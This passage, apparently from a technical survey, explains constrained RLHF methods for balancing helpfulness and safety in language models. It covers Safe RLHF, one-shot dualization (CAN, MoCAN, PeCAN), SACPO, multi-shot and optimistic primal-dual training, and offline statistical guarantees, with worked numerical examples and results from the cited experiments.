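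The curve can show that a threshold is out of reach. If a point lies beneath the curve, some policy attains it, but PPO may not find that policy. The curve is also based on the learned score, which is only an estimate of what people want. A response that the score overrates by 1 receives $e^{1/\beta}$ times too much weight, which is a factor of 4 at $\beta=0.72$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several independently trained reward models reduces the resulting loss, assuming their errors cancel on average. Averaging does not remove an error that all of the models share.

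### Whether good enough is enough, and who decides

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bases its case for thresholds on the work of the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people rarely maximise everything they care about. They look for options that are good enough in most respects, which he called satisficing. For a language model, this means maximising one main quality, such as helpfulness, and requiring others, such as safety, only to reach acceptable levels. Its method, SITAlign, does this during generation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Because SITAlign keeps a main objective, it is a constrained optimisation rather than a pure feasibility problem.

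The evidence for thresholds is a small experiment on harmlessness. A seven-billion-parameter model answered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety judgements, and a reward model scored the answers on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers in each of six score ranges were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90 per cent for answers scoring −12 or more. This suggests that pushing scores much beyond −12 adds little harmlessness and may reduce helpfulness. A comparison between SITAlign and a method that maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness is consistent with this. SITAlign did better on helpfulness by 22.3 per cent, measured by how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the baseline's, while the weighted method did better on harmlessness.

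An obvious objection is that someone must choose the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* holds that this is not particularly hard in practice, because GPT-4's verdicts can suggest a value and human feedback can refine it. Those verdicts can show how much harm goes with each score, but they can't determine how much harm is acceptable. A cut-off that lets through nearly one harmful answer in ten might suit a joke generator but be indefensible for a medical service. Khalifa and colleagues also had to choose their target of 50 per cent women, since nothing in the biographies determines it. RLHF requires choices too, because its outcome depends on $\beta$ and, with several rewards, on their weights, but those numbers are harder to argue about than a stated rate of harm. The number −12 has no meaning outside that one reward model, and the 90 per cent figure may not hold for a different mix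 of prompts or a different model's answers.

The evidence also doesn't match the constraint, because the experiment concerned individual answers that scored above −12, whereas SITAlign constrains the expected score. A policy whose answers score 0 half the time and −24 half the time has a mean of −12 and satisfies such a constraint, although half of its answers fall in a range that GPT-4 judged less favourably. A developer could instead use Khalifa and colleagues' features to define one that is 1 when an answer scores at least −12 and 0 otherwise, and require its average to be at least 0.95. If the 90 per cent figure carries over to the new policy, at least 85.5 per cent of all answers will then be harmless. Raising 0.95 to 1 would increase that minimum only to 90 per cent, so a developer who needs 99 per cent would have to move the cut-off to a score at which the measured rate of harm is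 low enough.

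## Solving the safety constraint before training: one-shot dualization

Once a developer has chosen a threshold, an algorithm has to find the multiplier that enforces it. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the multiplier while the policy trains. Some later methods first calculate the multiplier from scored responses of the reference policy, then train the policy once. All the methods in this section maximise an objective under constraints, so none solves a pure feasibility problem.

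### Safe RLHF and why its updates can oscillate

Safe RLHF fits two models to human judgements, a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a second model for harm. If $g$ is the harm score with its sign reversed, so that higher means safer, the problem has the form that Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, give it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\ge 0 .$$

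The algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ together. PPO trains the policy to score well on $r+\lambda g$. The multiplier rises while average safety is below zero and falls while average safety is above zero, but never becomes negative. This can produce a cycle, because the multiplier may have risen too high by the time average safety reaches zero. The policy then becomes safer than required, the multiplier falls, and the policy drifts back towards unsafe answers.

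Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a game whose simplest version has two numbers. One player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The balance point is $x=y=0$. If both take steps of size $\alpha$ along their own gradients,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha x_t,$$

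then $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\alpha^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the players circle the balance point and move about 0.5 per cent further from it in every round. In RLHF the KL penalty damps the policy's side of this motion, but nothing damps the multiplier's side. Standard guarantees therefore cover only the average of all the policies visited, as Li and colleagues point out, whereas a developer deploys the last one.

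### The dual function

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the alternation. They require the new policy to be safer than the reference policy by a stated margin $b_j$ in each of $m$ respects:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[g_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g_j]\ge b_j .$$

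Write $h_j=g_j-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g_j]-b_j$ for the amount by which a response exceeds the requirement. The constraints become $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_j]\ge0$. For fixed multipliers, folding them into the objective leaves an ordinary RLHF problem with the reward $r+\lambda\cdot h$. The best value of an RLHF objective is $\beta\log Z$, as the derivation of the Gibbs policy showed, so the best value here is

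$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,e^{(r(x,y)+\lambda\cdot h(x,y))/\beta}\Big].$$

This is the dual function. It contains no trained policy, so a developer can estimate it from responses the reference policy has already produced.

The right multiplier minimises $D$. For a feasible policy, the added term $\lambda\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$ is never negative when $\lambda\ge0$, so $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the objective of every feasible policy. Minimising $D$ gives the tightest such bound. If some policy strictly exceeds every requirement, the Gibbs policy for the minimising multiplier attains this bound and is the solution.

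Finding the minimum is easy because $D$ is convex. Its slope at $\lambda$ is the average of $h$ under the Gibbs policy for that $\lambda$, and its curvature is the variance of $h$ under the same policy, divided by $\beta$. A variance cannot be negative, so the slope never decreases, and any point where the slope is zero is a minimum. With several constraints, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. Huang and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique unless some weighted sum of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone, in which case one requirement duplicates or opposes others. When the minimum is unique, gradient descent converges to it at a geometric rate once the iterates are close.

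Take the three responses A, B and C again, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and safety scores 0, 1 and 1. Let their helpfulness now be 1, 1 and 0, set $\beta=1$, and require a mean safety of at least 0.8, which is a margin of 0.3 over the reference. The dual function is

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\big(0.5\,e^{1-0.8\lambda}+0.3\,e^{1+0.2\lambda}+0.2\,e^{0.2\lambda}\big).$$

| Multiplier | Dual function | Slope (mean safety minus 0.8) | A, B, C |
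|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | −0.372 | 0.572, 0.343, 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.616 | −0.130 | 0.330, 0.538, 0.132 |
| 1.678 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.200, 0.642, 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.047 | 0.153, 0.680, 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.138 | 0.062, 0.753, 0.185 |

The first row is plain RLHF, which makes the model less safe than the reference policy because A is helpful but less safe. The dual function has its minimum at $\lambda\approx1.678$. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to choose each step, goes from 1 to 1.588 and then to 1.675. The solution gives A a probability of 0.2, the same as in the nearest feasible policy, but divides the rest in favour of B, since B is as safe as C and more helpful. Its objective, average helpfulness minus the KL divergence, is $0.842-0.268=0.574$, which equals the minimum value of the dual function.

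### Slater's condition

Slater's condition requires that some policy strictly exceed every limit. It holds in the example because a policy that always answers B has a mean safety of 1. If the developer raised the threshold to 1, no policy could exceed it. The dual function would then keep falling towards 0.015 as $\lambda$ grew without reaching it, so no finite $\lambda$ would minimise the function. With a threshold of 1.1, which no policy can meet, the dual function would fall without bound. With a large enough sample of responses, minimising the dual function can therefore reveal an impossible requirement before any training.

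For a single safety constraint, Wachi and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy, since a policy that ignores helpfulness can refuse anything risky. A second requirement, such as a limit on refusals, may rule out such a policy. Wachi and colleagues also use the condition to bound the multiplier. If a known policy exceeds the threshold by $\xi$, the multiplier is at most the gap between the best attainable objective and that policy's objective, divided by $\xi$. In the example, the reference policy with A removed has an objective of −0.093 and exceeds the threshold by 0.2. The best attainable objective is at most the unconstrained optimum, 0.865, so the multiplier is at most $(0.865+0.093)/0.2\approx4.8$.

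### CAN, MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang and colleagues call the resulting procedure CAN, for constrained alignment via dualization. It first minimises the dual function, which has one unknown per constraint, and then trains the policy once on the reward $r+\lambda\cdot g$. A developer who wants to change the margin or $\beta$ can reuse the same scored responses for the first stage. The procedure has two versions, which differ in where the scores come from.

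MoCAN is the version for developers who have a reward model and safety models. The reference policy generates several responses to each prompt, the models score them, and gradient descent finds the multiplier. In the second stage, MoCAN pairs the responses and labels one of each pair as preferred by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the combined score. In the example, the combined scores of A, B and C are 1, 2.678 and 1.678, so B would be labelled the preferred response in 84 per cent of its comparisons with A. DPO then trains the policy on these labels. MoCAN is offline in both senses, because the policy generates nothing during training and nobody supplies new judgements.

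PeCAN uses preference data with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. It runs DPO once on each set of labels to train a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model. By the DPO derivation, $\beta\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the safety-only model $\pi_g$ equals the safety score up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels because the constraint is a margin over the reference policy. PeCAN can therefore use the two models' log-probability ratios in place of the scores, both in the dual function and in the artificial labels for a final DPO run. With one safety constraint, PeCAN trains three models in total, and "one-shot" refers only to the final run.

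Huang and colleagues tested both versions with a single constraint on a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model, which can give unsafe answers. The prompts and pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training and 3,000 test comparisons. MoCAN used the reward and harm models released with Safe RLHF. To find the multipliers, they scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained a model at each of eight multipliers and compared its gain in safety score on the test prompts with the gain predicted from the dual function.

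The predictions ranged from −1.42 to 5.39. Six lay within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the measured gains, one at the very edge, and the other two lay just below theirs. This is good evidence that the calculation transfers to a real network, but weaker evidence that the constraint holds, because those six intervals also extend below the predicted margin. The same model supplied the safety scores for training and testing, so testing would not reveal an error in that model.

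As an independent check, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with the original model's. MoCAN was the safest method they compared at any given level of helpfulness, and PeCAN did slightly worse. They attribute part of the difference to the scores, because the reward and harm models gave better-calibrated predictions of human choices on the test set than the DPO models' log-probabilities.

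About 600 prompts were enough to estimate the multiplier, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt the estimate was too high, especially for large margins. This is probably because a small sample contains few very safe responses, so a larger multiplier is needed to give those few enough weight. Each training run took about 15 hours on one A6000 graphics processor. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours on a faster A100 for an earlier method that updates the policy and multiplier together, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate papers.

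### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

The exponential of a sum is a product, and Wachi and colleagues use this to split the training into two steps. The constrained solution is the Gibbs policy for helpfulness alone, $\pi_r$, reweighted by the safety score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_r(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the example, helpfulness alone gives probabilities of 0.572, 0.343 and 0.084. Multiplying the last two by $e^{1.678}\approx5.35$ and normalising all three gives 0.200, 0.642 and 0.158, as before.

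Their algorithm, SACPO, first aligns the reference policy on helpfulness data. It then aligns the resulting model on safety data, using that model as the new reference and $\beta/\lambda$ (about 0.60 in the example) as the new KL coefficient. Each step can use DPO or another method that needs no reward model, such as KTO, which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The two datasets don't need to share prompts, and in theory the order of the steps makes no difference. The factorisation depends on the particular KL divergence in the RLHF objective and fails for other measures of distance.

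SACPO does not calculate the multiplier $\lambda$, and Huang and colleagues object that a conservatively chosen value may not solve the original problem. Wachi and colleagues also propose a variant that merges models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety. In their experiments, SACPO improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness of a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model more than Safe RLHF did.

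### The gap between distributions and networks

The formula for the dual function assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but the second stage trains a neural network, which can represent only some of them. If the best available network reaches a mean safety of 0.75 at the calculated multiplier, it needs a larger multiplier to reach 0.8, and a one-shot method does not detect this shortfall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, raise this objection and measure the problem by a parametrization gap $\nu$. For every policy, there must be a network whose probabilities on each prompt differ from the policy's by at most $\nu$ in total absolute value, and whose KL divergence from the reference policy differs from the policy's by at most $\nu$.

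Let $P$ be the best value of the objective over all feasible distributions, and $D_p$ the minimum of the dual function when only networks are allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that $D_p$ and $P$ differ by at most a constant times $\nu$. The guarantee for the policy itself is weaker. If training finds the best network for the one-shot multiplier $\lambda$, its average safety differs from that of the exact solution by at most

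$$\sqrt{2L\,(M+\beta+M\|\lambda\|_1)\,\nu},$$

where $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers, $M$ is the largest absolute value of $r$ or $h$, and $L$ is the greatest curvature of the dual function. The error in the objective is also of order $\sqrt\nu$.

In the three-response example, $M=1$ and $L=0.25$, so the bound is about $\sqrt{1.84\,\nu}$. With $\nu=0.01$, the theorem allows mean safety to be 0.136 too low. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a $\nu$ of about 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues consider a small gap reasonable because large networks can approximate any function and aligned models stay near the reference policy. But Khalifa and colleagues had difficulty training GPT-2 to use the word "amazing", so this assumption calls for caution, at least with small models.

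Zhang and colleagues' own method is multi-shot, meaning that it trains the policy several times and corrects the multiplier in between. It starts from the one-shot multiplier. After each round of DPO, the current model generates responses and the safety model scores them. The method then raises the multiplier if the measured gain is below the margin and lowers it if the gain is above. It needs no new human labels, but it must sample from the policy during training.

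They compared the two approaches on the same base model, dataset and score models as Huang and colleagues had used. Both approaches trained for four epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs, the multi-shot method also generated and scored 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, which added about two and a half hours, for a total of about six hours. The table shows the measured gains over the reference policy.

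| Required safety gain | One-shot: safety | Multi-shot: safety | One-shot: helpfulness | Multi-shot: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The multi-shot models reached the required average in six cases out of seven and the one-shot models in two. Their average distance from the requirement was 0.74, against 1.52, and they were more helpful in every case. The advantage in precision is not uniform, since at a requirement of 9 the multi-shot model overshot by 2.42 and the one-shot model by only 0.57. (The multi-shot results for requirements of 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, so they may come from a single model.)

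These results don't show that the parametrization gap caused the shortfall. Huang and colleagues' one-shot model with a predicted gain of 2.82 achieved a gain between 2.49 and 3.07, whereas Zhang and colleagues' one-shot model with a requirement of 3 gained only 0.35. Both models had the same architecture, so part of the shortfall probably comes from how the two groups ran the training. The theory does not predict a multi-shot advantage either. Its bound for the multi-shot policy is also of order $\sqrt\nu$ and contains an additional term that grows when the dual function is nearly flat around its minimum. Multi-shot training is useful in practice because it measures the trained model and corrects the multiplier, whatever the source of the error.

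Zhang and colleagues also constrained harmlessness and humour at once, using a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. They tested 14 pairs of margins. The trained model reached both required averages for seven pairs and missed by less than 0.04 for four more. Helpfulness fell as the margins rose, from a gain of 1.11 when both were 0.2 to a loss of 0.02 when both were 1. The experiment did not include a one-shot baseline.

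### Optimistic updates and the last iterate

Li and colleagues describe all these methods as versions of one loop, which improves the policy for the current multiplier and then updates the multiplier using the average of $h$. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps on the policy before each multiplier update, while a multi-shot method trains the policy for longer. A one-shot method uses the exact Gibbs formula for the policy to find the multiplier, and trains the policy only after that.

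Their own method returns to frequent updates, but each round first calculates provisional values of the policy and the multiplier, then uses them to make the actual updates. Researchers call such a step optimistic because it acts on a prediction of the next gradient. In the game with $x$ and $y$, a simple version replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. At $\alpha=0.1$, the distance from the balance point then shrinks by about 0.5 per cent in each round, whereas the plain rule increased it by about the same amount.

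For policies that can be any distribution, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier, $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\lambda_t$, converge to the solution:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, suitable step sizes and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least some $p_{\min}>0$. For a neural network, it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the error in each policy update and on $p_{\min}$. For language, $p_{\min}$ is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least likely 100-token response has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$.

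They illustrate the difference with two responses, one helpful but risky and the other safe. The constraint caps the risky response's probability at 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference policy, so the solution is the reference policy itself. With $\beta=0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, plain updates oscillate without settling, while optimistic updates converge. However, linearising simultaneous plain updates around the solution shows that they also converge when started nearby if both step sizes are below $\beta/(0.3\times0.7)\approx0.24$.

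The same caution applies to their experiment with the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model, in which they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make plain updates unstable. The optimistic version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores than the plain one. It used ordinary PPO for the policy and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, so the algorithm they tested is simpler than the one they analysed. They did not compare it with one-shot or multi-shot training.

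## Guarantees computed from a fixed set of comparisons

A one-shot method finds the right multiplier for the scores it is given. Those scores are estimated from a limited number of human comparisons, and any errors in them carry over to the policy. In the three-response example, the calculation gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.200, 0.642 and 0.158, for a mean safety of 0.8. If B's true safety score is 0.7 rather than 1, the policy's true mean safety is $0.642\times0.7+0.158\approx0.607$. With the correct score, the multiplier would have been about 4.18 instead of 1.68, and the probabilities of A, B and C would have been 0.046, 0.513 and 0.441.

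An error of this size is easy to make. Raters judging safety choose B over A 67 per cent of the time if the true gap is 0.7, and 73 per cent if it is 1. In 200 comparisons, they would choose B about 134 times in the first case and 146 times in the second, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap extends about 0.3 either way.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) bound this error and its effect on the final policy. They maximise one group's average reward, less a KL penalty, while requiring the average reward of a second, protected group to reach a minimum $\tau$. This problem has an objective, so it is constrained optimisation rather than a pure feasibility problem. The data are a fixed log of $N$ comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses drawn from the reference policy and one verdict from each group. The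 same mathematics applies if the two verdicts concern helpfulness and safety. The method collects no new judgements, and it does not need to sample from the policy because it computes the policy's probabilities exactly over a finite list of responses.

### The confidence radius

The method describes each response by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, of length at most 1. It assumes that each group's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with a weight vector $\theta$ of length at most $B$. It then computes an estimate $\hat\theta$ for each group by maximum likelihood.

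How far $\hat\theta$ can be from the truth depends on what the raters compared. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $V=\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top+\nu I$, where $\nu$ is a small number that makes $V$ invertible. A theorem that Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both groups' estimates satisfy

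$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top V(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\;R_N=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(3/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\nu B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}},$$

where $C$ is a numerical constant. The matrix $V$ makes the bound tight for features that varied a lot between the compared responses and loose for features that hardly varied.

The number $\gamma$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest possible gap between two scores. When raters almost always prefer one response, more comparisons add little information about how much better it is. The radius is proportional to $1/\gamma$, and $\gamma$ falls from 0.105 for $B=1$ to 0.0025 for $B=3$.

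The radius gives a bound of $R_N\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$ on the error in any single response's score. The largest such error is $\varepsilon_r$ for the first group's scores and $\varepsilon_g$ for the protected group's. The error in a policy's average score is often smaller, and the same formula bounds it with the policy's average features in place of $\phi$. These bounds hold for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data.

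### The dual-only algorithm

With estimated scores, the dual function at a multiplier $\lambda$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r+\lambda\varepsilon_g$. Latham and Moharrami's first algorithm minimises this estimated function. It starts at $\lambda=0$ and stops there if the estimated average already meets the threshold. Otherwise, each step raises $\lambda$ by the current shortfall divided by $L$, an upper bound on the function's curvature. In the example, $L=0.25$, and the multiplier goes from 0 to 1.489, 1.617 and 1.656, approaching 1.678 from below. After $T$ steps the algorithm returns the last policy $\hat\pi$, which satisfies

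$$\text{true shortfall}\le\varepsilon_g+\frac{L\Lambda}{T+1},\qquad \text{loss in the objective}\le\min\Big(2\varepsilon_r,\frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big)+\Lambda\varepsilon_g,$$

where $\Lambda$ is an upper bound on the estimated multiplier. More computation shrinks the term with $T$, but only more data can shrink $\varepsilon_g$.

The two kinds of error cause very different losses. With $\beta=1$, $\Lambda=2$ and errors of 0.05 in both sets of scores, the loss is at most 0.00125 from the first group's errors and 0.1 from the protected group's. Based on this bound, a developer who can afford more labels should collect them for the constrained quality.

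Both errors shrink in proportion to

$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{Ns}},$$

where $s$ measures how much the compared responses vary in the direction in which they vary least. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Latham and Moharrami point out that $s$ is at most $2/d$, so the dependence on the number of features is worse than it looks.

### Certified feasibility

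The first algorithm can return a policy that breaks the constraint, because its iterates approach the threshold from below and the scores may be too high. A second, conservative algorithm avoids both problems. It raises the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau+\varepsilon_g$ and finds an interval for the multiplier whose lower end gives a policy that misses the raised threshold and whose upper end gives one that meets it. It then repeatedly halves this interval and returns the policy at the upper end. That policy's estimated average is at least $\tau+\varepsilon_g$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true average is at least $\tau$. The loss in the objective is at most the first algorithm's bound with $2\Lambda\varepsilon_g$ in place of $\Lambda\varepsilon_g$, plus a term that shrinks quickly with each halving.

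Before searching, the algorithm checks whether the raised threshold is attainable, using the greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated score for the protected group. If this policy's estimated average exceeds $\tau$ by more than its error bound, that certifies Slater's condition for the true problem. If the estimated average does not exceed $\tau+\varepsilon_g$, the algorithm stops and returns no policy. The outcomes for the example with $\tau=0.8$ are as follows.

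| Largest error in the safety scores | Raised threshold | Multiplier | A, B, C | Estimated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.200, 0.642, 0.158 | 0.574 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.03 | 0.150, 0.683, 0.167 | 0.482 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 0.100, 0.723, 0.177 | 0.370 |
| 0.20 or more | 1.00 or more | none | no policy returned | – |

With an error bound of 0.3, which would cover the mistake about B, the algorithm returns no policy. The requirement can still be met, because a policy that always answers C has a true mean safety of 1. Latham and Moharrami show that the algorithm is sure to return a policy if some policy's true mean safety exceeds the threshold by more than $2\varepsilon_g$. If the greedy policy's estimated average plus $\varepsilon_g$ is still below $\tau$, no policy is feasible at the stated confidence. With an error bound of 0.05, the example's data would be enough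 to certify thresholds below 0.95 and rule out thresholds above 1.05, but not to decide those in between.

### Experiments

Latham and Moharrami tested the first algorithm on synthetic problems with 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and known rewards. The shortfall and the loss in the objective, averaged over five random seeds, both fell to nearly zero as the log grew to 3,000 comparisons.

Another experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 training and 7,000 test comparisons. A frozen text encoder supplied 768 features. The policy chose between the two recorded responses to each prompt, so no language model was trained. The objective was safety, and the constraint required average helpfulness of at least −0.6473, which is 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's average to the greedy policy's.

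| | Reference, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Estimated helpfulness | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Estimated shortfall | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0 |

The experiment used the same fitted scores for training and testing, so the result shows that the search works, but not that people would find the chosen responses helpful enough. The theory doesn't certify the policy either. The theorems don't cover the experiment's heuristic step size or averaged multiplier, and the larger of the two fitted weight vectors had a length of about 116. With $B=116$, $\gamma$ is about $10^{-101}$, and the error bound is uninformative until the log contains roughly $10^{200}$ comparisons. Even with the tighter radius derived in an appendix, it would need more than $10^{100}$.

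### Four assumptions

The theory assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. A language model normally does this, but an unlikely response may still be missing from the logged comparisons. If response C had a reference probability of 0.001, only about two in 1,000 comparisons would compare it with another response, and its score would remain very uncertain. The guarantee would still hold, but its error bound would be too large to be useful.

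Linearity is a more demanding assumption. The features can come from a neural network, as long as that network stays fixed while the weights are fitted. The confidence radius therefore does not automatically apply to an ordinary reward model, whose whole network is trained on the comparisons. If no weighted sum of the features reproduces people's judgements, some error remains however many comparisons the developer collects, and the radius does not account for it. In the example, the radius would cover a score of 1 for B caused by an unlucky sample, but not one caused by a feature missing from the encoder.

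Identifiability requires the compared responses to differ in every direction of the feature space. If every long answer in the log cites sources and no short one does, a developer can't tell from the verdicts whether raters value length or citations, and so can't predict the score of a policy that writes long answers without sources. Even when the process that generates the comparisons meets the identifiability condition, a finite log may not. For 768 features and 95 per cent confidence, Latham and Moharrami's general bound guarantees adequate variation only with at least 132,000 comparisons. A developer can instead measure the variation directly in the log.

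Finally, the algorithms need exact averages over prompts and responses. This is practical for a known list of prompts with a few candidate responses each, but not for free text generation. The halving procedure is especially sensitive to errors in these averages, because each step depends on whether the estimated average is above or below the raised threshold. Using only a sample of the prompts that users will send adds further error. With scores that span one unit, an average over 1,000 sampled prompts can miss the true average by about 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence, even for a policy fixed in advance.

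### Absolute and relative thresholds

Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so an absolute threshold requires choosing a zero point. If all three safety scores in the example rise by 0.1, the maximum probability of A under a threshold of 0.8 rises from 0.2 to 0.3. This problem is easy to miss in the linear model, which gives a score of zero to a response whose features are all zero. Raters never see such a response, so that zero point has no meaning for them.

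With a margin of 0.3 over the reference policy, the constants cancel and A's limit stays at 0.2. Latham and Moharrami note that this is a different constraint, though. A model that improves on a dangerous reference policy by 0.3 may still be dangerous.

A developer who wants an absolute threshold has to collect another kind of judgement. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a common solution, in which raters also label each response safe or unsafe. In the cost model, each label counts as a comparison with an imaginary response of cost zero, so a response with zero cost is equally likely to be labelled safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model on absolute safety labels instead of pairwise comparisons.

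Even with such an anchor, a cost limit is meaningful only on the scale of the cost model used to set it. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) varied a limit on average cost from 1.4 to 1.6, as scored by their training cost model. A second cost model from the Safe RLHF project gave the resulting policies average costs from −2.5 to 5.6.

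### An average over a fixed set of prompts

Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee concerns an average over a fixed distribution of prompts. It does not cover each individual prompt or response, and it no longer holds if users send a different mix of prompts. Very safe responses can also offset unsafe ones in the average, as they can under SITAlign's limit on the expected score. Peng and colleagues call this weakness "safety compensation".

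They demonstrated the effect with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer. They then penalised only the positive part of each cost, so that safe responses could not offset unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe responses but did not eliminate them. If the average penalty were zero, every response would be safe according to the cost model.

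A less demanding option is to set a separate threshold for each category of prompt. Latham and Moharrami's error bounds for a returned policy extend to several constraints, but the convergence rates of their two algorithms do not.

### SACPO's statistical bounds

Wachi and colleagues had already derived bounds for SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and then for safety, under a similar assumption of linear rewards. Let $u_r$ and $u_g$ be the uncertainties in a response's helpfulness and safety scores, and let $\hat\lambda$ be the multiplier used in place of the correct $\lambda^*$. If the trained policy meets the threshold on the estimated scores, its true shortfall is at most

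$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[u_g\,e^{2\Gamma/\beta}\big],\qquad \Gamma=u_r+\lambda^*u_g+B\,|\lambda^*-\hat\lambda| .$$

The exponential makes this bound very sensitive to error. In most of their experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1. With $B=1$, an error of 0.5 in the multiplier alone multiplies the bound by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Du and colleagues object that more data need not reduce this error, because SACPO does not calculate the multiplier. Under the same condition, Latham and Moharrami's reasoning limits the shortfall to $\varepsilon_g$, with no exponential and no dependence on the multiplier.

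SACPO's bound has the advantage of averaging the uncertainty over the responses of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, so the log needs to cover only those responses well. But nobody knows $\pi^*$, so a developer cannot compute the bound from the data.

### Primal-Dual DPO

Du and colleagues supply the missing procedure for setting the multiplier. Their algorithm first trains a helpfulness model $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO. In each of $K$ rounds, it then trains a policy on the safety comparisons, with a loss that contains the current multiplier and the probabilities under $\pi_r$, and corrects the multiplier according to the new policy's average harm, as multi-shot training does. This takes two language models, whereas methods with separate reward and cost models need three. The reference policy cancels in their loss, leaving exactly the loss of SACPO's second step when that step uses DPO, so the new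 element is the repeated correction of the multiplier.

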